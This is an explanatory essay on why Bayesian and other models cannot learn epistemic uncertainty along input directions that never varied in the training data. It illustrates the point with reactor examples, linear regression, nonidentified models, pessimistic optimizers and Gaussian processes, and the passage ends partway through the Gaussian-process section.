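# Why epistemic uncertainty cannot be learned in directions the training data never varied

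## What epistemic uncertainty is, and what it means for a direction never to vary

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Many statistical and machine-learning models output an estimate of it with each prediction, so that users can tell a well-supported prediction from a guess. People need this estimate most when they want to try an input unlike any in the training data, but that is also when the data provide the least evidence for it.

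For example, the operators of a chemical reactor might log its yield at several hundred flow rates over three years, always running it at 80 °C. An engineer fits a model to the log and passes it to an optimizer, a program that searches for the settings with the highest predicted yield. The optimizer can change both the flow rate and the temperature, but the log has no data from any temperature other than 80 °C. The model will still predict a yield for 90 °C, perhaps with an error bar, but the width of that error bar has to depend on something other than observed effects of temperature.

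The fitted model here is a *surrogate*, a model that people fit to past evaluations and then optimize in place of the true objective, because experiments on the real plant are slow, costly or dangerous. Sometimes no new experiments are possible during the search. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines offline optimization as the search for good solutions using only a fixed set of earlier evaluations.

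### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone guessing how a fair coin will land and someone with no Swahili guessing whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may both put the odds at even. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this example to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that can produce the same probability. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it. Uncertainty about the coin is *aleatoric* because the outcome itself varies, and no amount of data removes that variation. In the reactor log, the day-to-day spread of yields at one flow rate is aleatoric, while ignorance of the yield at 90 °C is epistemic.

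Bayesian statistics gives the epistemic part a definite form. The modeller starts from a set of hypotheses, each of them a complete rule that assigns a yield (or a distribution of yields) to every flow and temperature. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the *posterior*:

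p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h)

Epistemic uncertainty at a setting is low if the hypotheses h that keep substantial posterior probability given the data D all predict nearly the same yield there, and high if they disagree. When two hypotheses have equal likelihood, the data leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged and so do not distinguish between them.

Epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of hypotheses as well as the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a classifier that labels points positive inside a rectangle and negative outside it. If the modeller allows only rectangles parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the data gives the same label to some new points. If the modeller also allows tilted rectangles, those points become uncertain, even with the same data. A small reported uncertainty can therefore result from plentiful evidence or from a narrow set of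 hypotheses, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

Textbook definitions usually add that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) ties it to the parameters of a trained model and notes that a larger training set would shrink it. Statisticians have complained that "reducible" is vague here, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns the complaint into a theorem with a very small example. There are two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At input 0 every label is a fair coin flip, whatever the hidden bit. At input 1 the label equals the hidden bit. All the training data come from input 0, and the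 task is to predict the label at input 1. However many training examples there are, the right forecast is still fifty-fifty. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label with certainty, and a single observation at input 1 would remove it.

Young concludes that one has to ask *which* data would reduce an uncertainty. Another year of logs at 80 °C would make the reactor's flow curve more precise, but an afternoon at 90 °C would provide the first evidence about the effect of temperature. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore best understood as uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that more data *of the right kind* would reduce.

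More training data can raise epistemic uncertainty at points outside the region the data covers. In a synthetic regression problem, Young set up two hypotheses that agree wherever training points fall and differ outside that region. As the number of training points went from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point outside rose from about 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a fair coin flip has an entropy of about 0.69 nats). The extra points reduced the uncertainty that the two hypotheses shared, so their disagreement stood out more. The effect is tiny and the set-up is artificial, but the textbook definition would lead one to expect the term to fall.

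### Ways for a direction never to vary

In the simplest case, temperature is 80 in every row of the log, which anyone can see by scanning the column. The surrogate takes temperature as an input and has some rule for how yield depends on it, but no data in the log could contradict that rule.

Constant combinations are harder to spot. Suppose the reactor takes two feeds, A and B, and the operators always set them so that the flows add up to 10 litres a minute. Some rows have 3 litres of A and 7 of B, others 5 and 5 or 7 and 3, and each column on its own looks well explored. A search that tries 7 litres of each stays inside the recorded range of both feeds and yet moves to a total of 14, which never occurred. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, write the condition in general form: there are constants c₁, …, cₘ, not all zero,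 and a number c₀ such that

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀

for every training example x. A *never-varied direction* is an input, or a linear combination of inputs, of this kind. The lone temperature column is the case where one constant is 1 and the others are 0. Izmailov and colleagues concentrate on linear combinations because the layers of ordinary neural networks begin by taking them; for networks that multiply their inputs together, other dependencies cause the same trouble.

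A model can also discard temperature even when the log includes it. The earlier layers of a neural network turn its raw inputs into numbers called internal features, and the network bases its prediction on those. If the features don't depend on temperature, 80 °C and 90 °C produce identical features, and a method that judges uncertainty by distance from the training data *in feature space* assigns both the same confidence. This is called feature collapse. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the training objective of one family of models encourages it. Because the log has a temperature column, an engineer might reasonably assume that the error bar takes temperature into account.

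Or the log may have no temperature column. The surrogate then cannot take 90 °C as an input, so its prediction and its uncertainty are the same at every temperature. If the temperature had drifted while the operators were keeping the log, the yields would have had unexplained scatter, and the model would have counted it as aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a missing input can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. But if the temperature never moved, there was no extra scatter, and the model's output does not reflect the gap as either kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) makes the corresponding point about parameters, that uncertainty about something a model does not represent cannot shrink, whatever one calls it. An optimizer using such a surrogate cannot select a temperature, but it may still change the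 temperature indirectly, for example by choosing a flow rate that overwhelms the cooling system.

Real data are often nearly, but not exactly, constant in some direction. Young finds that when a small share η of the examples comes from the otherwise missing region, uncertainty does fall as data accumulate, but the number of examples required grows as 1/η. If one record in ten thousand is taken at 90 °C, a log of a thousand records will probably contain none, so the direction has effectively not varied.

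### Why optimization makes the gap matter

People usually check a fitted model by holding back a random part of the data and comparing the model's predictions with it. For the reactor, every held-back record is also from 80 °C, so the surrogate may do very well on them, but its score gives no information about temperature. Calibration checks, which compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, don't reveal the problem either. The fifty-fifty forecast in Young's example passes all of them. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to forecast yields at 80 °C. The statistician George Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, made a similar distinction about happenstance data, which are records of a process that nobody varied on purpose. A regression on such data may forecast a series usefully and still be totally misleading about causes.

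An optimizer chooses its inputs by their predicted value. If the surrogate's prediction happens to rise with temperature, a search that maximizes the prediction will go to the highest temperature the engineer permits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the name *extremal Goodhart* for failures in which optimization pushes a proxy outside the range where it tracked the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers and has learned that longer answers are better because they always were in its training data.

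Even when every input varies, good average accuracy may not be enough to find a function's minimum. Qian and colleagues review a result by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can approximate these functions well on average from a moderate number of samples, and standard methods minimize them easily when they can query the function directly. But with only a polynomial number of samples, no algorithm can guarantee a value closer than about one half to the minimum. The samples determine almost all of the function's values, but not the few facts needed to locate its minimum. For several classes of problem, Qian and colleagues prove that it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the optimizer's path. The reactor surrogate may not meet this condition, because the path may pass through 90 °C.

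A common remedy is to charge the search for uncertainty. Write μ(x) for the predicted value at input x and σ(x) for the predicted standard deviation. The *lower confidence bound* is

LCB(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x)

where κ (kappa) is a positive number that the engineer picks. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes the lower end of such an interval as a pessimistic estimate of the objective. A *pessimistic optimizer* maximizes this bound, or a worst case over several hypotheses, in place of the prediction itself. For a quantity to be minimized, such as drag, the pessimistic choice is the upper bound.

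The multiplier κ can be set from data instead of by judgment. *Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) adjusts it until the bound covers a target share of the outcomes in a validation set. But if the validation set comes from the same log, all of its outcomes were also recorded at 80 °C, so κ is fitted only to errors at that temperature.

### The thesis and the claim against it

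If a direction never varied in the training data, any two hypotheses that make the same predictions at its observed value have equal likelihood, even if their predictions differ elsewhere. Their relative probabilities therefore stay the same as in the prior, and any uncertainty the model outputs about movement in that direction comes from its prior, its architecture or its training settings. Adding more data with the same constant value does not change this.

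The records can still change the reported uncertainty at an untried temperature. Many priors link the yield at 90 °C to the yield at 80 °C, for instance by assuming that yield changes smoothly with temperature. Under such a prior, a well-measured yield at 80 °C narrows the error bar at 90 °C. But the strength of that link is itself an assumption about temperature, and the records can't be used to test it. The thesis also doesn't imply that the reported uncertainty is too small or too large. Concluding that pessimistic optimizers are unsafe requires a further claim, because a prior can give untried temperatures a wide error bar as readily as a narrow one.

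The opposing claim is that an optimizer that accounts for its model's uncertainty will avoid settings where evidence is missing. It starts from the intuition that error bars are wide before there are any data, and that data shrink them nearby but leave them wide further away. *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, by Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, spelled out this intuition in 1995 and showed that, for a broad class of regression models, a single data point reduces the variance in its neighbourhood, over a distance that the prior determines. Izmailov and colleagues report that users of Bayesian neural networks expect the same, because many hypotheses fit the data and their disagreement should signal unfamiliar inputs.

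People who build optimizers rely on uncertainty estimates. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) calls these estimates critical for preventing reward hacking, in which an optimizer exploits errors in a surrogate model, because an offline optimizer cannot run a new experiment to correct a bad prediction. In engineering design, *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) optimizes a confidence bound to reduce the risk that model errors mislead the search.

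*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) provides experimental support too. It withheld part of a two-dimensional input space from several models of turbulent flow. All of them predicted poorly in the withheld part, and each model's reported uncertainty rose there along with the error. Both inputs varied during training, so the experiment concerns a missing region, not a direction that never varied.

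The claim is strongest in safe Bayesian optimization, where the optimizer runs real experiments one at a time. The algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) tries only settings whose lower bound is above a safety threshold, and has a proof that these settings are safe with high probability. Such proofs require an assumption about the unknown function. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies the usual assumption as a known upper limit on a norm that measures the function's size and roughness, and replaces it with a known limit on the function's steepness.

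For the reactor, the disagreement comes down to one inequality. At a given flow rate, a pessimistic optimizer prefers 80 °C to 90 °C only if

κ × [σ(90) − σ(80)] > μ(90) − μ(80)

that is, only if the extra uncertainty at 90 °C, multiplied by κ, outweighs any extra yield that the surrogate predicts there. The opposing claim is that this will generally hold where evidence is missing. According to the thesis, whether it holds depends on assumptions about temperature that the log cannot check.

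## Linear regression with an input held constant

In linear regression, the engineer can compute both the extra yield and the extra uncertainty at an untried setting exactly. Suppose the model of the reactor is

y = a + wz + noise

where y is the yield, z is the distance of one input from its average in the log, a is the yield at that average, and the slope w is the change in yield per unit of the input. The noise is Gaussian with variance s² and represents the aleatoric scatter. The slope has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ² (tau squared), independent of the prior on a. Write n for the number of runs in the log and v for the variance of the input across those runs. The numerical examples that follow are constructions for illustration, not measurements from a real plant.

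### The posterior variance of a slope

The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, the reciprocal of the variance, because for Gaussian distributions the precisions from independent sources add up. The prior contributes a precision of 1/τ². A run at distance z from the average contributes z²/s², since a change in the slope shifts the expected yield of a distant run a lot and that of a run at the average not at all. Over the whole log these contributions come to nv/s², which gives

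Var(w | D) = 1 / (1/τ² + nv/s²)

With τ = s = 1, the posterior variance of the slope is:

| Variance of the input, v | 100 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of runs and the variance of the input enter the formula only as a product. An input with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1 therefore needs ten thousand times as many runs to give the same precision. If the input never varied, the product is zero however many runs there are, and the posterior variance remains τ², the prior variance the modeller chose.

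The formula doesn't include the yields. Williams and colleagues point out that, given the noise variance, the error bars in this class of models don't depend on the measured outcomes. The engineer could therefore have calculated the error bar at 90 °C from the planned settings before measuring any yields. Williams and colleagues also prove that additional data never increase the variance that comes from uncertainty about the weights. The increase that Young found in an artificial problem therefore can't occur here, but the variance in a constant direction doesn't decrease either.

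### Nonidentified models

The last row of the table follows from a rule that requires neither straight lines nor Gaussian distributions. Let θ stand for all the parameters other than w. If w has no effect on the model's predictions for the training data, the likelihood p(D | w, θ) is the same for every w and reduces to p(D | θ). If the prior also treats w and θ as independent, the posterior is

p(w, θ | D) ∝ p(w) × p(θ) p(D | θ)

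The data appear only in the part that concerns θ, so w keeps its prior distribution p(w). Izmailov and colleagues prove this for a first-layer neural network weight whose input is always zero, using the same two conditions.

Statisticians call a model *nonidentified* when several sets of parameter values give the same distribution of observable data. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, notes that a Bayesian can still obtain a posterior from such a model if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

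When the input is held constant, an engineer cannot get a neutral error bar for the slope by using a completely flat prior. Poirier warns that improper priors of this kind can produce improper posteriors, and the variance formula gives a simple case. If τ is infinite and v is zero, the formula divides one by zero.

A proper posterior may look ordinary even when the data had no effect on it. The blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives the example of a parameter between 0 and 1 with a Beta(2,2) prior, which has a single peak at 0.5. If the data are uninformative about the parameter, the posterior is also Beta(2,2), with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

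Statisticians have long disagreed about how much nonidentification matters. San Martín (2018) writes in *Identifiability of structural characteristics* that most Bayesian statisticians since Dennis Lindley's 1971 review have maintained that it causes no real difficulty, but argues that the Bayesian approach is far from free of difficulty. For the reactor, nonidentification becomes a real problem once an optimizer can change the temperature.

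### When a pessimistic optimizer stays put

Let t be the number of degrees above 80 °C, and give the temperature slope a prior with mean zero and variance τ², independent of everything else in the model. The log leaves this prior as it was. At flow rate f, the predicted yield μ(f) is then the same at every temperature, while the variance grows with the square of t. The lower confidence bound is

LCB(f, t) = μ(f) − κ√(σ²(f) + τ²t²)

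This is largest at t = 0 for every flow rate, so the pessimistic optimizer may change the flow rate but always leaves the temperature at 80 °C.

This result supports the opposing claim, and it holds for any positive κ and any positive τ, so the modeller doesn't have to guess the size of the temperature effect correctly. If κ were 0, the optimizer would score 80 °C and 300 °C equally because their predicted yields are the same, and a small penalty for uncertainty breaks the tie in favour of 80 °C. Even a prior standard deviation of 0.001 per degree is enough if the search finds the exact maximum. If temperature changes the flow rate that the plant can reach, however, the two inputs can no longer be chosen separately.

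The argument assumes that the prior has mean zero and that the slope is independent of whatever the data do determine. Suppose the engineer violates the first assumption by expecting the yield to rise by 1 per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.3. At κ = 2, the lower bound then rises by 0.4 per degree where other sources of uncertainty are negligible, and the optimizer heats the reactor. This is unsurprising, because the engineer explicitly put that expectation into the prior. The second assumption is much easier to violate without noticing.

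### The same log and opposite decisions

Suppose that the operators also add a catalyst, always at 1 gram per litre, and that the engineer models its effect without centring the dose:

y = b + wx + noise

Here x is the dose itself and the intercept b is the yield without catalyst. The priors on b and the slope w are independent with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 for b and 2 for w. After many logged runs, the average yield at 1 gram is known to be 3, so b + w = 3.

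The log gives no information about how to divide the 3 between the intercept and the slope, so the priors decide. They divide it in proportion to their variances, 1 and 4, and the slope receives four fifths:

mean of w = 3 × 4 / (4 + 1) = 2.4

standard deviation of w = √(4 × 1 / (4 + 1)) ≈ 0.89

At a dose x above 1 gram, the predicted yield is 3 + 2.4(x − 1) and its standard deviation is 0.89(x − 1). With κ = 2, the lower bound is about 3 + 0.61(x − 1), which rises without limit as x increases. So the pessimistic optimizer chooses the largest dose the engineer allows, even though every run in the log used a dose of 1 gram.

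A second engineer has the same data, slope prior and κ, but sets the intercept's prior standard deviation to 10 instead of 1. The slope then has a posterior mean of 0.115 and a standard deviation of 1.96. The lower bound falls by about 3.8 for each gram above 1, and it also falls as the dose decreases from 1 gram. The optimizer therefore keeps the dose at 1 gram, the opposite of the first optimizer's decision. The decision switches at an intercept prior standard deviation of about 1.27.

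More runs at 1 gram wouldn't determine the slope. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the first engineer estimates the slope as 2.395 after a hundred runs, with a standard deviation of 0.898. After a million runs, the estimate is 2.400 with a standard deviation of 0.894. The extra runs measure the yield at 1 gram more precisely, but the engineer still needs the prior to infer a slope from that yield.

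The first engineer's prior, with a standard deviation of 1 on the intercept, amounts to a belief that the reactor would yield little without catalyst, and a chemist may have good reasons for that belief. If the yield is near zero at 0 grams and 3 at 1 gram, it is sensible to infer a positive slope between them. But the optimizer uses the slope above 1 gram, where that inference also requires yield to be linear in dose. A catalyst whose effect levels off at 1 gram would fit the log equally well.

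Gustafson's analysis explains why the slope's standard deviation fell from 2 to 0.89 even though the dose never varied. He splits the parameters into a part that determines the distribution of the data and a remainder. With enough data, the first part becomes known, while the remainder keeps its prior distribution conditional on the first part. Here the data determine b + w, the yield at 1 gram. Under the first engineer's prior, this sum has a correlation of 0.89 with the slope, so learning the sum also changes the slope's distribution. With the wide intercept prior, the correlation is only 0.20.

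The distribution of one combination of the two parameters does stay exactly the same. For the first engineer it is w − 4b, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.47 both before and after the log. Izmailov and colleagues find such combinations in the first layer of a neural network for any direction in which the training inputs never varied, provided all the weights and biases have the same prior variance. Gustafson observes that the posterior for a nonidentified quantity is often much narrower than its prior, so a large drop in standard deviation is poor evidence that the data identify the quantity.

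Econometricians describe the same problem with *identified sets*. The identified set for a quantity contains every value that would still be possible if we knew the distribution of the data perfectly. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, Bayesian sets of highest posterior density leave out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets, which don't use a prior, extend beyond its boundaries. The identified set for the catalyst slope is the entire number line, because any w fits if b = 3 − w. Yet the first engineer's 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 4.15, which excludes every negative slope.

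Routine data preparation can change the decision too. If the first engineer subtracts the average yield from every record before fitting, the fitted level is 0 instead of 3. With the same prior standard deviations, the posterior mean of the slope is then 0 and the optimizer stays at 1 gram. The subtraction changes the meaning of the intercept prior, which now represents a belief that the yield without catalyst is close to the average yield with it.

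Williams and colleagues warn that independent priors of equal width on all the weights are not generally sensible, because what they imply depends on the functions that the weights multiply. They recommend choosing the prior on the weights to match a desired prior on the predictions. For the catalyst, the engineer could put one prior on the yield at 1 gram and an independent prior on the effect of changing the dose. This restores the case in which a pessimistic optimizer leaves the dose unchanged.

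Centring the columns is not always enough when a *combination* of inputs is constant. Suppose the flows of the two feeds always add up to 10 litres a minute, and swapping a litre of B for a litre of A raises the yield by 3. The log then determines the difference between the two slopes but not their sum, which is the effect of adding a litre to each feed. If the slopes have independent priors of equal width, the data leave the prior on the sum unchanged, and a pessimistic optimizer keeps the total at 10. But if the engineer gives A's slope a prior standard deviation of 3 and B's one of 0.5, the model attributes most of the difference to A. The sum then has a posterior mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 0.99. At κ = 2, the lower bound rises by about 0.87 for each litre added to each feed, so the optimizer increases the total.

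A few runs at another dose would reduce the uncertainty about the slope, which even a million runs at 1 gram can't do. Suppose the yield at 1 gram is known to be 3, and a single run at 2 grams, with a noise standard deviation of 1, yields 2. The first engineer's slope estimate drops from 2.4 to 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.67, and the second engineer's drops to −0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.89. Both pessimistic optimizers now stay at 1 gram. After twenty runs at 2 grams with an average yield of 2, the estimates are −0.80 and −0.99, with standard deviations of about 0.22, and both optimizers reduce the dose.

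### How software can change the error bar

Most engineers use a library instead of deriving these formulas. The documentation page for `sklearn.linear_model.BayesianRidge`, part of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes a Bayesian linear regression that can return a standard deviation with each prediction. By default, the program centres the inputs before fitting, which is the safe way to treat a single constant column. Two recent corrections show that much can still depend on the implementation.

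The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list a fix that makes the program also centre new inputs when it computes the predictive variance. Before that, by the algebra above, a constant temperature column would have contributed τ²T² to the variance, where T is the uncentred temperature, instead of the correct τ²(T − 80)². The error bar would have been narrowest at 0 °C. Since the predicted yield doesn't depend on temperature in this model, a pessimistic optimizer using that error bar would have cooled the reactor towards 0 °C, unless the engineer had centred the column beforehand.

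The other correction concerns logs with fewer runs than inputs. These logs always have directions in which the data never varied, because n points can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. scikit-learn's *Version 1.7* (2025) changed the program to use a full matrix decomposition, so that it estimates the posterior covariance correctly for these logs. A reduced decomposition omits some of the directions without variation, and the formula then gives them zero variance instead of their prior variance. A pessimistic optimizer would have applied no penalty for moving along them.

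### A variable missing from the log

If the log has no temperature column, the regression has no temperature slope, and the intercept includes whatever effect 80 °C has on the yield. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 3 at the average flow rate. After a hundred runs with a noise standard deviation of 1, the epistemic standard deviation of that prediction is about 0.1. Then a heater fault raises the reactor to 90 °C, and the true average yield at that flow rate falls to 1. The model still predicts 3 ± 0.1, so its error is about twenty times its epistemic standard deviation.

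The operators might not notice right away. With the noise included, the standard deviation for a single run is about 1, so a run with a yield of 1 is only two standard deviations below the prediction. Roughly one run in twenty is that far off by chance, in either direction.

If the log had included the temperature, and the modeller had given its slope a prior standard deviation of 0.2 per degree, the epistemic standard deviation at 90 °C would have been about 2, the same size as the error. That width would have come from the prior, not from evidence. Leaving the variable out has the same effect as setting τ to zero for its slope. A data-cleaning script that deletes constant columns because they can't improve the fit has this effect without the modeller deciding on it.

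A modeller who suspects that something is missing can put it into the model anyway, with a prior on its effect. Gustafson discusses this approach in health research, where a realistic model often has to connect the data researchers have to the data they would have liked. In one of his examples, researchers want to estimate how common a trait is in each of two populations, but have only two imperfect tests for it. The general model has eight unknowns, and the test results determine only six. If the researchers assume that the tests make their errors independently, six unknowns remain and the data can usually determine them. But two tests with similar chemistry will probably tend to fail on the same people. The assumption removes the uncertainty from the output without any evidence that the tests are independent.

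Counting unknowns does not reliably find such gaps. With three populations and no independence assumption, the model has nine unknowns and the data provide nine numbers. Gustafson reports a proof by Hanson and Johnson that the model is still nonidentified.

### Finding never-varied directions with a rank check

To find directions in which the logged inputs never varied, an engineer using linear regression can subtract each column's average and compute the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that direction. Izmailov and colleagues show that any never-varied direction is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of inputs minus the rank of the centred table, which is the number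 of independent directions in which the data vary.

For example, take three runs with 3, 5 and 7 litres of feed A, 7, 5 and 3 litres of feed B, and a constant temperature. The covariance matrix for the two feeds is

[ 4  −4 ]
[ −4  4 ]

The matrix has an eigenvalue of 8 for the direction in which A rises and B falls, and an eigenvalue of 0 for the direction in which both rise together. The temperature, which was held constant, adds a second eigenvalue of 0. So although the table has three columns, the inputs varied in only one direction. The engineer can also use this result to check a proposed setting. Moving from the average to 7 litres of each feed adds 2 litres to both, and the inputs never varied in that direction.

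The check doesn't use a prior, so it flags the catalyst dose even for the first engineer, whose slope looked well measured. Comparing the slope's prior and posterior variances would have been misleading in that case, because the variance fell from 4 to 0.8.

Real measurements rarely give an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and the size of a small one depends on the units of the inputs. The variance formula provides a better threshold. For a direction with an independent prior, the share of the posterior precision that comes from data is

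(nv/s²) / (1/τ² + nv/s²)

With v = 0.0001, a hundred runs and τ = s = 1, this share is about 1%. The design matrix has full rank, but the slope estimate comes almost entirely from the prior.

The engineer should apply the check to the columns the model uses, including any squares and products. If the operators ran the reactor only at 70 °C and 90 °C, temperature varied, but its squared distance from 80 °C was 100 in every run. The data then determine a straight-line effect but not a curve, and finding the best temperature between 70 °C and 90 °C requires the curve. The check misses nonlinear constraints unless the table includes a suitable column. For example, if the operators always kept the product of two inputs fixed, the raw columns would pass the check, but their logarithms would reveal the constraint. No calculation on the table can reveal a variable that nobody recorded.

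### Learning a typical slope from the other inputs

One objection to the thesis is that the varied inputs can provide indirect evidence about the constant one. With a *hierarchical prior*, the modeller treats the prior width τ as unknown and learns it from the data. BayesianRidge does roughly this, estimating one precision for all the slopes. If ten varied inputs have slopes of around 0.3 in size, the estimate of τ will be near 0.3, and it will apply to the constant input's slope too. Starting from τ = 1, the error bar for that slope would shrink to about a third of its width, even though the input never varied.

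The objection is correct but incomplete. The data have changed the uncertainty in a never-varied direction, and if the inputs really are alike, they have improved it. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show the stronger result that a prior can sometimes make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense even though it is nonidentified in frequentist theory. They also find that in other situations it is better to work with the nonidentified model than to add assumptions that identify it.

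But this indirect evidence about the constant input depends on the assumption that its slope comes from the same population as the others. The log can be used to test whether the ten varied slopes resemble one another, but not whether the eleventh resembles them. The assumption may not hold, because operators often have a reason for keeping an input constant. They may keep the temperature at 80 °C because the reaction is so sensitive to it, or they may never have touched a setting because it makes no difference. If each input had its own unknown width instead of a shared one, with independent priors on those widths, the log would leave the prior on the constant input's width unchanged.

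Slopes for litres and grams are also not directly comparable, so modellers usually divide each input by its standard deviation before assuming a common width for the slopes. A constant input has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be scaled this way, and the modeller has to choose its unit on some other basis. If the learned width of 0.3 applies per degree Celsius, the effect of a 10°C increase has a standard deviation of 3. If it applies per degree Fahrenheit, the same increase is 18°F and its effect has a standard deviation of 5.4.

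Learning the prior's mean slope as well as its width can lead a pessimistic optimizer to change the constant input. Learning the width alone doesn't, because the slope's mean is still zero. Suppose that all ten varied inputs raise the yield, with slopes that average 1 and have a spread of 0.3. If the prior's mean is also learned, the constant input has an expected slope of nearly 1, with a standard deviation slightly above 0.3. At κ = 2, the lower bound rises by almost 0.4 per unit, so the optimizer increases the input even though nobody has ever changed it.

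### Assumptions in the directions that did vary

A broader objection is that constant inputs are not a special case, because all generalization needs assumptions. Even predicting the yield at 5.5 litres a minute from runs at 5 and 6 assumes that the yield doesn't behave unusually in between.

More data can reduce a disagreement about a slope only if the input varies. Suppose two engineers have prior means of 2 and −2 for a slope, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise and the input both have a variance of 1, their posterior means differ by only 0.04 after a hundred runs. If the input variance is 0.0001, they still differ by 3.96. If the input is constant, they differ by 4 however many runs they log. Varying an input can also expose a wrong model. For example, if the yields at both ends of the flow range fall below the fitted line, the engineer can see that the relation is curved.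 The log can't reveal a similar error about temperature, which was held constant.

This contrast has limits. Data outweigh the prior only among hypotheses that the prior allows, so a model restricted to straight lines will never converge on a curve, even if the yields clearly follow one. Runs between 3 and 7 litres also don't test a prediction at 30 litres, but a linear model extends its well-measured slope that far, and its error bar grows slowly. In the example with an input variance of 1 and a hundred runs, the slope contributes a standard deviation of about 1 at 10 units from the average, the same amount as moving a constant input by one unit. A pessimistic optimizer that uses this model may therefore penalize a change in an input that never varied much more heavily than moving a varied input far outside its recorded range.

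## Gaussian processes: the lengthscale the data cannot set

The linear models of the reactor assumed that yield changes linearly with temperature. Engineers who don't want to assume a shape often use a Gaussian process. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) call it the model of choice in most Bayesian optimization in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The modeller specifies a prior mean, which is the expected output before any data, and a *kernel*, a formula for the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. When that covariance is high, a measurement at one input strongly affects the prediction at the other.

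The squared-exponential kernel with one lengthscale per input is

k(x, x′) = S × exp(−(x₁ − x₁′)² / 2ℓ₁²) × … × exp(−(x_D − x_D′)² / 2ℓ_D²)

Here D is the number of inputs, and S, the signal variance, is the prior variance of the output at any one setting of the inputs. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) stresses that this kernel is a product of one factor per input. If an input's lengthscale is very large, its factor is close to 1 for any realistic change in that input, so the model treats the output as nearly flat in it.

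Modellers usually fit the lengthscales by maximizing the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density of the measured outputs y after averaging over all the functions that the prior allows. Its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π

where n is the number of runs and K is the matrix of covariances between them, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. In an illustration by Cai, only one of two inputs affected the output, and both varied across 120 points. The fitted lengthscales were about 1.7 for the active input and about 140 for the inert one. The second number reflects evidence, because that input moved and the output didn't respond. A constant input can have an equally long fitted lengthscale without any such evidence.

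### Moving an input that never varied

Suppose the engineer permits temperatures from 70 °C to 90 °C and scales that range to a length of 1. The log contains only runs at 80 °C, so 90 °C is a distance d = 0.5 from all of them. The yields are in units of their standard deviation, and the prior mean is zero. These numbers are again made up for illustration.

Changing the temperature of a candidate setting by d multiplies its covariance with every logged run by the same factor:

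r = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the temperature lengthscale. The posterior mean is proportional to these covariances, so it shrinks by r. The amount by which the data reduce the variance depends on their squares, so it shrinks by r². If μ₀ and σ₀² are the predicted mean and variance at 80 °C for the same flow rate, the prediction at the new temperature has

mean = rμ₀

variance = S − r²(S − σ₀²) = S(1 − r²) + r²σ₀²

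Far from 80 °C, the prediction returns to the prior, with mean zero and variance S. The lengthscale determines how soon. With S = 1, μ₀ = 1.5, σ₀ close to 0 and κ = 2, the predictions at 90 °C are:

| Temperature lengthscale | r | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.00 | −1.93 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 |

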